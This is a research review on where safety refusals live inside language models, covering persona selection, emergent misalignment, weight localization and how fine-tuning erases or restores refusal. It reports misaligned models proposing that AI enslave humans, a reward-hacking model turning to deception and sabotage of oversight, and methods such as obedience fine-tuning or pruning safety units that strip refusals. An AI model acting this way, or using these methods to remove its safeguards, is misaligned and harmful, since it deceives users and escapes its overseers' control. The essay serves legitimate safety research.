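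Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the answerable prompts from those for their counterparts, which gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. In the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The signal specific to knowledge refusals emerged mainly in the last few layers. The shared part of the two directions was associated with words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separated words about availability and uncertainty from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

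The overlap was lopsided. A probe trained to detect safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals scored only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge probe partly learned to detect invented names. That would help it on its own task, where it scored about 95%, but not on harmful requests.

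Training order also mattered. Teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced the models' general ability and factual accuracy, whereas the reverse order preserved both. This suggests that the two kinds of refusal share parts with each other and perhaps with other skills, but it doesn't establish that either needs the other. A better test of that would be to erase the safety direction and count how often the model still admits ignorance.

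### Selecting a character

Developers usually teach honesty and refusal as traits of one character, a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this character comes largely from pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, a model learns to simulate them. These simulated characters are called personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

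A forum copy of the essay, *the persona selection model*, describes this selection as an update of probabilities. Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of those who would not:

new weight ∝ old weight × chance that this character gives this answer

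Suppose there are only three possible characters, and training consists of answers in which the Assistant puts a security flaw into a program without being asked.

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of writing the flaw | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Weight after one example | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Weight after two examples | 1% | 36% | 63% |
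| Weight after five examples | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Carelessness is the best explanation after one example, but malice becomes a better one as the examples repeat. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, so the weights would barely have changed.

Marks and colleagues regard the strictest version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates such weights, as somewhat too strong. They also do not rule out that post-training teaches new skills.

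If they are right, safety behaviours use something learned in pretraining. That would not mean a model's skills need those behaviours, since a malicious character can program as well as a careful one.

Some evidence from inside models supports the idea. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Other studies found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of all features. These new features often concern refusal, which is consistent with the refusal direction in Olmo 3 being mostly new. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding reused representations than new ones.

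### Emergent misalignment as a test

The persona selection model predicts that narrow training can change behaviour broadly if the training is evidence about character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. They then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, meaning harmful, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. In some answers, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

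The eight questions were selected. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The second control is more informative because it changed only the apparent motive for writing the code.

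Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did not become broadly misaligned, and the insecure-code models typically kept refusing explicitly harmful requests. Refusal and the rest of the Assistant's character can therefore change separately, and neither seems to depend on the other.

The effect does not require post-training either. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at a higher rate than in the corresponding assistant. The base model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a web program. An answer in that format can be both insecure code and a misaligned statement, which makes the size of the difference uncertain.

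A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the theory would have seemed to fit equally well if the model trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers. One reply was that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The commenter conceded that it was harder to explain away another result, in which a model trained to use outdated bird names began answering as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states.

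#### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They trained it on part of the model's pretraining data and compared how active its 2.1 million features were before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code. Of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

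The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect does not depend on learning to refuse.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by using reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the broad change probably drew on something the model already represented. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

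A little retraining mostly reversed the effect. After 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, and 120 examples of correct health advice brought the rate to 0.5%. By the logic of the restoration test, fine-tuning had suppressed the old character rather than deleted it. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

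#### Where the features come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, and amplifying a single feature in Gemma 3 27B gave 62%. In the three models where they ran the comparison, random features had almost no effect.

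They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of the answers or their machine-written phrasing must matter. The persona selection model can explain this, since an answer given in the Assistant's place reveals much more about the Assistant than a story about a villain does. But that explanation came after the result, and the theory would be more convincing if its supporters had predicted the result.

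Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs such a representation. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the difference in activations to find a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

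The effects are large and well controlled, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked the fine-tuning itself rather than just its spread to other behaviour. The directions also came from a finished assistant, so either pretraining or post-training could have created them. The results from base models and from GPT-4o are better evidence of an origin in pretraining.

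The theory also allows that fine-tuning could damage the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning degrades a model's ability to keep characters distinct, in addition to shifting the Assistant towards a worse character. To separate the two effects, it proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while holding the model's answers in other personas constant. If the Assistant still turned malicious, that would show that the shift can occur without the loss of that ability.

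### Motives that no pretrained character explains

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character to start from. Marks and colleagues cite networks that learned chess and Go without human games to imitate. They think language models mostly reuse personas because post-training consists largely of conversations, which suit a human-like character. They did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but they expect that scaling it much further would create opportunities for motives to develop outside any persona.

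The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now but argues that it will fail for superhuman systems. Pretraining data contain no real superintelligent character to select, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Long reinforcement learning would bias this extrapolation towards whatever solves programming and mathematics problems, which is not how people acquire their values. A commenter replied that the traits selected earlier would probably persist as the model improved, because it would never suddenly have to invent a new character.

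The character may also keep its name while its traits change. In a scenario quoted in the discussion of *the persona selection model*, training on long tasks gradually changes the model's standard of honesty so that a convenient evasion no longer counts as a lie, and useful subgoals, such as acquiring resources, become goals in their own right.

A model might be dishonest without simulating a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, but the system as a whole still conceals what it knows.

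Experiments with current models do not settle the matter. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's unfinished message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model predicted the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the outcome leading to the harmful task 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal odds. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions in text other than the Assistant's replies, which could mean that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text or that the model has acquired preferences of its own.

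Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, is closer to the worry about long reinforcement learning. Vetter and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among those who found that reinforcement learning with badly specified rewards can cause emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues tested a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight. This looks more like habits shaped by the reward than a switch to a villainous character learned in pretraining. But the toxic persona feature did become more active, so a pretrained character may still have played some part.

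## Which weights safety training changes

Safety training changes a model's weights. Undoing those changes should damage skills such as mathematics or conversation if they rely on the same weights, and should otherwise do little harm. Yu and colleagues identified their refusal circuits by switching neurons on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. Other researchers work on the weights directly, copying some from one model to another, freezing some during later training, or splitting the whole change into simpler parts.

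### Copying weights into a less safe model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe model with the same architecture, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They did this with two pairs of models. The first was a DeepSeek reasoning model and RealSafe-R1-7B, which is the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second was Llama 3.1 8B and a safety-trained version of it. They tested only requests that the safer model refused and the less safe one answered, so the refusal rate should rise from 0% with no weights copied to 100% with all of them copied.

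The table shows the largest test, on the DeepSeek pair. Zong and colleagues chose the harmless requests in a similar way, to reveal wrongful refusals.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP blocks, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

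The MLP blocks carry most of the refusal behaviour, as Zong and colleagues conclude, but they also hold about 87% of the weights in each layer of this architecture. Relative to their size, the MLP and attention weights contributed about equally. The Llama pair gives better evidence that refusal is concentrated in the MLP blocks. Attention holds about a fifth of the layer weights in that pair, yet copying the attention weights produced no refusals on two of three sets of 30 requests, while copying the MLP blocks produced 4 and 17 on the same two sets.

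Zong and colleagues searched for particular layers by dividing the MLP blocks into groups of four layers and adding one group at a time, always choosing the one that raised refusal most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but this result is weaker than it first appears. In the larger test, they produced only 13 refusals on their own, against 11 for layers 20 to 23. In one of the Llama searches, no single group produced any refusals, so a tie-breaking rule chose layers 8 to 11.

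The effect of copying one group also depended on which other groups were copied. On one set of 30 requests, the eight Llama groups produced 3 refusals in total when copied one at a time and 21 when copied together. Adding a group sometimes reduced refusals, which happened at some point in five of the six original searches. In the larger DeepSeek test, refusals fell from 64 with six groups to 61 with all seven, a difference small enough to be chance. Safety training adjusted all these layers together, so each may work properly only when the others supply the input it was trained on.

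A transplant shows that the copied weights are enough to produce refusal in a network that can already interpret the request. It doesn't show whether other skills depend on those weights. Researchers could test this by copying the old weights back into the safer model and measuring its other skills as well as its refusals.

### Removing and freezing units

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between complying and refusing, and to give a few stock refusals. Such a simple task should need only a small part of the model.

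Researchers scored each neuron and input channel by how much its activity varied on safety prompts and on ordinary tasks. Then they removed groups of these units from Llama 3 8B and measured the effect.

| Units removed | Share of model | Attack success rate | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.5% | 61.2% |
| Important only for safety | 1.4% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Important only for ordinary tasks | 6.8% | 20.0% | 44.4% |
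| Redundant | 6.6% | 12.5% | 60.8% |

Removing the safety units eliminated most refusals and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 3.6 points. In Llama 2 7B the drop was about 1.4 points, less than the 2.8 points lost by removing its "redundant" units. Safety looks mostly detachable by this measure. But Li and Kim class the remaining 85% of Llama 3 as "complex" units, which serve both safety and ordinary tasks. They assigned that label by elimination, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much of the model the two share.

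Li and Kim then froze the safety units and the most important complex ones, about 7.5% of the model, while fine-tuning it on harmless instructions. They trained the partly frozen models for twice as long so that these models learned the new task about as well as the unfrozen ones. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 25.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 15.0% with the units frozen. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3, where they froze units only in the first 12 layers. On another set of requests, its rate rose from 1.5% to 61.2% without freezing and to 51.4% with it.

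A more extreme version of the experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. With all the safety and complex units in Llama 2 frozen, about 72% of the total, fine-tuning still raised the attack success rate to 13.9%. It had weakened refusal by changing units supposedly unrelated to safety.

Li and Kim also suggest limiting safety training to redundant units, so that it doesn't overwrite useful ones. They trained only the most redundant 20% of an early Llama model and compared it with a fully trained copy. The partly trained model scored 13.4% on school mathematics, against 8.8% for the fully trained copy and 9.2% before training. It gained less on a broad knowledge exam, scoring 33.7% against 37.8%. However, the training data were general instructions, and Li and Kim assume that the result carries over to safety.

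Results from other freezing experiments conflict. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety and one in which it did not. They also tested whether methods for finding "safety regions" identify the same weights from different sets of harmful prompts. With a method that selects neurons, the regions found in Llama 3 from ten datasets had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of neurons in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one). This is a strict measure, because if each region independently included 90% of the same true region, only 35% (0.9¹⁰) of that true region would appear in all ten.

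When Li and colleagues removed the neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlap fell to 0.19. The most consistent part of the safety region was therefore largely the part that ordinary tasks also use.

### Splitting a weight change into components

Neurons and individual weights may be the wrong units to look for. A model's weights form matrices, and subtracting a matrix before safety training from the same matrix afterwards gives the change that training made. Suppose the change is the matrix on the left:

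```
3   2   4       3   0   4       0   2   0
6   1   8   =   6   0   8   +   0   1   0
6  -2   8       6   0   8       0  -2   0
```

The rows of the first matrix on the right are one, two and two times (3, 0, 4). A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank 1, which means it responds to one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output. If the incoming activations are (3, 0, 4), this matrix outputs (25, 50, 50), a multiple of (1, 2, 2). If they are (4, 0, −3), it outputs zeros.

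The second matrix on the right also has rank 1, so the sum of the two matrices has rank 2. Singular value decomposition is the standard method for finding such rank-1 components and ranking them by size. Here the sizes are 15 and 3, and the larger component accounts for 15² / (15² + 3²), or 96%, of the change's total squared size. A change is approximately low-rank if a few components account for most of it, even when it alters every weight in the matrix.

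This helps explain why freezing individual weights works poorly. The large component in the example touches six of the nine weights, so freezing two or three of them would protect only part of it. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested freezing in a safety-trained Llama 2 7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 53.8%. Freezing the 10% of weights most important for safety lowered it to 34.0%, and freezing half of the weights lowered it to 18.4%. They then rewrote the matrices in coordinates based on the model's activations on harmful requests and its refusals. In those coordinates, freezing 10% lowered the rate to 14.7%.

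#### How few components are enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught refusal to reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank change added to them. A rank-1 change to each of the chosen matrices made the models about as safe as training all the weights did, and it preserved much more of their skill in mathematics, science and programming. In the 14-billion-parameter model, changing one type of MLP matrix in 16 middle layers was often enough.

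Full training did not produce this small solution on its own. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the weight changes from full training by stable rank, which is a change's total squared size divided by the squared size of its largest component. The example above has a stable rank of 234/225, or 1.04. For most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, full safety training produced values between about 40 and 100. The smallest change that can teach refusal is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary safety training changes the weights, and the extra changes may be what harms reasoning.

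They support that explanation with a proof for a simplified linear model. Once the added change has enough rank to learn the new task, the damage to the old one is at most roughly

damage ≤ C × surplus rank ÷ stable rank of the old skill

where C is the error of a model that has lost the old skill entirely. With one surplus rank, a skill with a stable rank of 100 would lose at most about 1% of C, but a skill with a stable rank of 2 could lose half. The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on perpendicular parts of the input, though, and whether safety is separate in that way is just what researchers dispute. The advantage of LoRA also disappeared in a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to instruction following being a lower-dimensional skill, but they did not measure its dimension, and that model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

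#### Strengthening the largest components

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how later fine-tuning affects the largest components of safety training. The researchers gave copies of Llama 2 7B preference training on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 33% for the model with the fewest safety examples and 15% for the one with the most. In every model, the largest safety components made up a smaller share of the total weight change after the mathematics training than before it. The models that lost the most safety tended to show the largest drop in that share.

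The exact rates are uncertain, since other tables in the paper give 47% and 11% for the same amounts of data. More safety data did not always help. In Mistral 7B, the rate after mathematics training rose from 12% with 22,500 safety examples to 22% with 65,600.

The evidence about the components themselves is stronger. In the Llama model with the most safety data, Perin and colleagues kept only the six largest components of the change to each matrix and discarded the rest. That was enough to bring the attack success rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. They then strengthened those six components:

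new weights = base weights + safety change + 1.25 × its six largest components

After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the strengthened model had an attack success rate of 7%, compared with 52% without strengthening. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rates were 9% and 63%. Accuracy after mathematics training was nearly the same, at 36.5% with strengthening and 37.1% without. Perin and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rates to a flatter region of weights, where small changes affect safety less.

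These results show that a few components can control whether a model refuses. Those components probably affect other behaviour too, because strengthening them too much made the models write nonsense.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested in five Llama and Qwen models whether the main directions in which safety training changes the weights form a subspace specific to safety, as several proposed defences assume. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. If this one is specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act mainly through it, while training on mathematics should mostly avoid it.

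They fine-tuned the finished assistants on either mathematics or harmful answers. Then they kept only the part of each update in the main directions of the original change from base model to assistant. For comparison, they separately kept the part in an equal number of directions chosen at random from the same change. The mathematics and harmful-answer updates had about the same share of their squared size in the main directions, so harmful training did not favour those directions. The table shows the effects of keeping a quarter of the directions, with harmfulness rated from 1 to 5.

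| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Main directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In Qwen, an update along the main directions had about twice the effect of one along random directions, whether it taught mathematics or harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any training has a large effect. Llama 2 fits that conclusion less well, because its main directions more than tripled the increase in harmfulness compared with random ones but added little to the gain in mathematics. This suggests that Llama 2's main directions matter more for safety than for mathematics, even if they don't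 affect safety alone.

The reverse test supports Ponkshe and colleagues more clearly. They trained on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the main directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics, and was no more selective than removing random directions.

They also compared the main directions of different updates. The overlap between safety training and harmful fine-tuning was never the largest, as it should have been if safety had its own subspace, since the two push the same behaviour in opposite ways. For the finished assistants, mathematics training and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. However, those two updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar regardless of the training data.

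Turning a base model into an assistant changes much besides safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. This training hardly worked, lowering Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own assistant scored 1.74. Failing to find a safety subspace in a model that has learned so little safety is weak evidence that none exists.

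Perin and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because a few directions can account for most of the safety that training adds even if other learning also uses them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, as Arditi and colleagues found, but they deny that this makes the direction a stable part of the model that developers could protect without hindering other learning. They tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in some more complicated way.

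### Why a small change can rely on the whole network

The rank-1 change to 16 layers that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested consists of roughly 300,000 numbers, in a model with 14 billion. These seem too few to hold an understanding of poisons, fraud and malicious code. More plausibly, they connect existing recognition of harm to refusal, as Zhou and colleagues concluded about safety training in general. In the small matrix above, the large component does nothing until earlier layers turn a harmful request into something like (3, 0, 4), and later layers must then turn its output, a multiple of (1, 2, 2), into a refusal. An experiment that locates the component has found this connection, but the layers that recognise harm and produce the refusal may be anywhere in the network.

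This could also be why freezing fails to protect safety completely. If later fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that harmful requests reach the frozen component as (4, 0, −3), the component outputs zeros and the model stops refusing, even though the frozen weights are unchanged. Real shifts may be less extreme. After a rotation of 40 degrees, like that of the moral representation in Olmo 3, a component that still read the old direction would receive about 77% of the signal. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether, after fine-tuning, harmful requests still produce the input that the frozen weights respond to.

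Earlier capabilities can depend on safety training only to a limited extent, because subtracting the entire safety change from a model's weights restores the model as it was before that training, with every skill it had then. At least one way of removing safety therefore leaves those skills intact, however entangled they have become with the safety behaviours. Subtraction could remove only skills that the model learned during or after safety training. Anyone without the earlier weights would have to find a less exact method.

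## Small models trained from scratch: is an old skill erased or covered over?

When fine-tuning makes a released model stop doing something, outsiders can rarely tell whether the skill is gone or merely unused, partly because they don't know everything its developer taught it. With small models trained from scratch, researchers choose every training example, so they know which skills the model learned and when. They can also measure how long a second model that never had the skill takes to learn it.

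### A wrapper over counting

Jain and colleagues used models that count letters to develop the idea of a wrapper over an old skill. They trained small networks on strings from an artificial grammar, each preceded by a marker specifying the task, such as counting how often "a" occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about "a" and 0.1% were about "b".

They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" on strings that each contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could learn to count "b", or it could use a shortcut and keep counting "a", then add one. The two methods give different answers on strings without this regularity. If "a" occurs four times and "b" seven times, counting "b" gives 7 and the shortcut gives 5.

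Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining used the shortcut. Their accuracy at counting "a" also collapsed, even though the shortcut depends on that count. A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the activations. When Jain and colleagues deleted the 5 to 15 neurons that made up the wrapper, the model counted "a" correctly again and got worse at "b".

Retraining also brought the skill back. Models that had often counted "b" in pretraining relearned to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely counted "b" took about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting "b" needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). So even when the probe and the deletions showed that the skill had survived, its survival could shorten retraining by as little as a third.

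The team repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never been trained on a story with a twist. The table shows the two versions in which fine-tuning had reduced twists to the control's level.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
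|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, version 1 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, version 2 | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never taught twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models had a clear head start, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a study that measured only the end result would have missed the difference. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the reported percentages match multiples of one sixteenth, which is consistent with as few as 16 stories per figure.

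The wrapper account fits gentle fine-tuning best. At the higher of two learning rates, the probe became less accurate in the models that had rarely counted "b". In another set of models, with weights compiled from a program, a high learning rate changed the counting itself when the data offered no shortcut.

Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task. Here the wrapper is refusal, and the skill underneath is helping with any request. Their experiments show that the skill underneath can survive, but not that a wrapper survives once further fine-tuning has disabled it. Separate evidence is therefore needed to tell whether lost refusal is erased or only covered over.

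### How long a covered skill lasts

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed suppressed skills through much longer training. Their artificial grammar builds sequences in four levels, roughly as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. At each level, a symbol can expand in any of six interchangeable ways, like synonyms. They pretrained a model with 12.6 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

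The model soon produced almost none of the other three expansions, which had made up half of its output. But when they appeared earlier in a sequence, it could still interpret them and predict the ending. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues attribute the two losses to different causes. Their training method moves each weight by roughly the same distance at every step, set by the learning rate. If the data keep pushing a weight the same way, its movements add up. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel:

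steady push: distance ≈ learning rate × number of steps

random pushes: distance ≈ learning rate × √(number of steps)

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a loss caused by steady pushes happen three times sooner, and one caused by random pushes nine times sooner. In the experiments, the model's output followed the first pattern and its representations followed the second. Continually pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could preserve the representations, but the output still changed as before.

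A language model with 34 million parameters behaved similarly. Luo and colleagues trained it on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representation of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about step 100. Renewed bilingual training restored French immediately if it began before then, but took much longer if it began later. In two larger models that write code, the researchers found the same separation between output and representation only in limited cases.

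These experiments also show why relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much of a skill survives. In the artificial grammar, models relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them, as long as the rules' representations were intact. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression.

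*DETER* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which pretraining suppressed a model's ability to predict medical text. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to reach normal performance as a model trained on data with the medical text filtered out. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that a model never learned something.

Fast relearning is also imperfect evidence that an old skill survived, because a model with broad pretraining may learn any new task quickly. One remedy is to compare how fast each model relearns a task with how fast it first learned it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) did this for robot control. A pretrained model regained forgotten tasks in under 10% of the steps it had originally needed, while a model without pretraining often needed at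 least as many as the first time.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that models often keep their knowledge but lose "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. They tested this with biographies of 200,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on 100,000 of these biographies, then trained it to answer questions about those people. Its second task was to answer questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data.

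Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on the second task, accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, briefly retrained them on half of the first task's questions, and tested them on the other half. The retraining questions did not reveal the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% in the copy from the end of the second task.

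This is strong evidence that the facts survived. It is weaker evidence that the old way of answering survived, because half of the first task's data should be plenty to teach a model how to answer such questions from scratch. This limit matters for safety because refusal is more like a way of answering than a stored fact.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence on that point. They trained a Llama 3 8B assistant on eight tasks in a row, including classifying the tone of financial statements. Its accuracy on that task fell to 0% after training on science questions, then rose to 62% after training on mathematical reasoning. Mathematics problems could hardly have taught it to classify financial statements, so the skill must have survived the training on science questions.

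#### Perpendicular changes and frozen layers

Zheng and colleagues explain spurious forgetting by the directions in which training changes the weights. The first 150 steps of training on the second task changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as training on the first task had, which suggests that those steps were undoing the earlier changes. Later steps changed the weights in directions closer to perpendicular to those of the first 150 steps, especially in the lowest layers.

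A proof for a simplified linear network shows how perpendicular changes can spare old information. Suppose a layer's old weights turn an input into (5, 0) and can produce outputs only along the first coordinate. A perpendicular change adds something along the second coordinate, such as (0, 3). The new output, (5, 3), still contains the 5, but later layers now receive an input they were not trained on. These shifts build up from layer to layer:

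final shift ≤ L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L − 1) × size of the input

Here L is the number of layers, ε limits the change to each layer's weights, and δ limits the size of the original weights. With ten layers and both limits at 0.01, the shift could reach about 11% of the input's size. Freezing the lowest layers should reduce the shift, because fewer layers contribute.

The proof assumes perpendicular changes, but the measurements support that assumption mainly for the lowest layers in the later steps, after accuracy had collapsed. The theory is therefore better at explaining why the facts survived the rest of training than why the model stopped answering correctly.

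When Zheng and colleagues froze the input embedding (which turns words into numbers) and the seven lowest layers, and stopped training once the model had learned the second task, its accuracy on the first task was 44%, compared with 11% without freezing. Among the other methods that used no old data and didn't sacrifice the second task, the best reached 23%. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised this to 77%. But when a model had to learn ten successive sets of facts, freezing six layers lowered its final average accuracy from 62% to 51%.

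### Restoring refusal with ten examples

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether lost refusal is spurious forgetting too. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, which initially refused every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it for ten steps on ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful but cast the model as completely obedient. Its refusal rate fell to 0.2%. Ten more steps on ten refusals that the original model had written raised the rate to 99.2%.

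Freezing the six lowest layers during the obedience training kept the refusal rate at 98.9%, while freezing three left it at only 20.4%. The model with six frozen layers may have failed to learn the obedient role, which a test on harmless requests could have shown.

Other researchers have found equally fast recovery. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 harmless examples, which raised their attack success rates from 0% to between 60% and 86%. Ten safety examples brought the rates back to 0%. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports recovery from a single selected example after fine-tuning on 100 harmful ones. The results differed by only 1 to 2 percentage points depending on which model had written the refusal.

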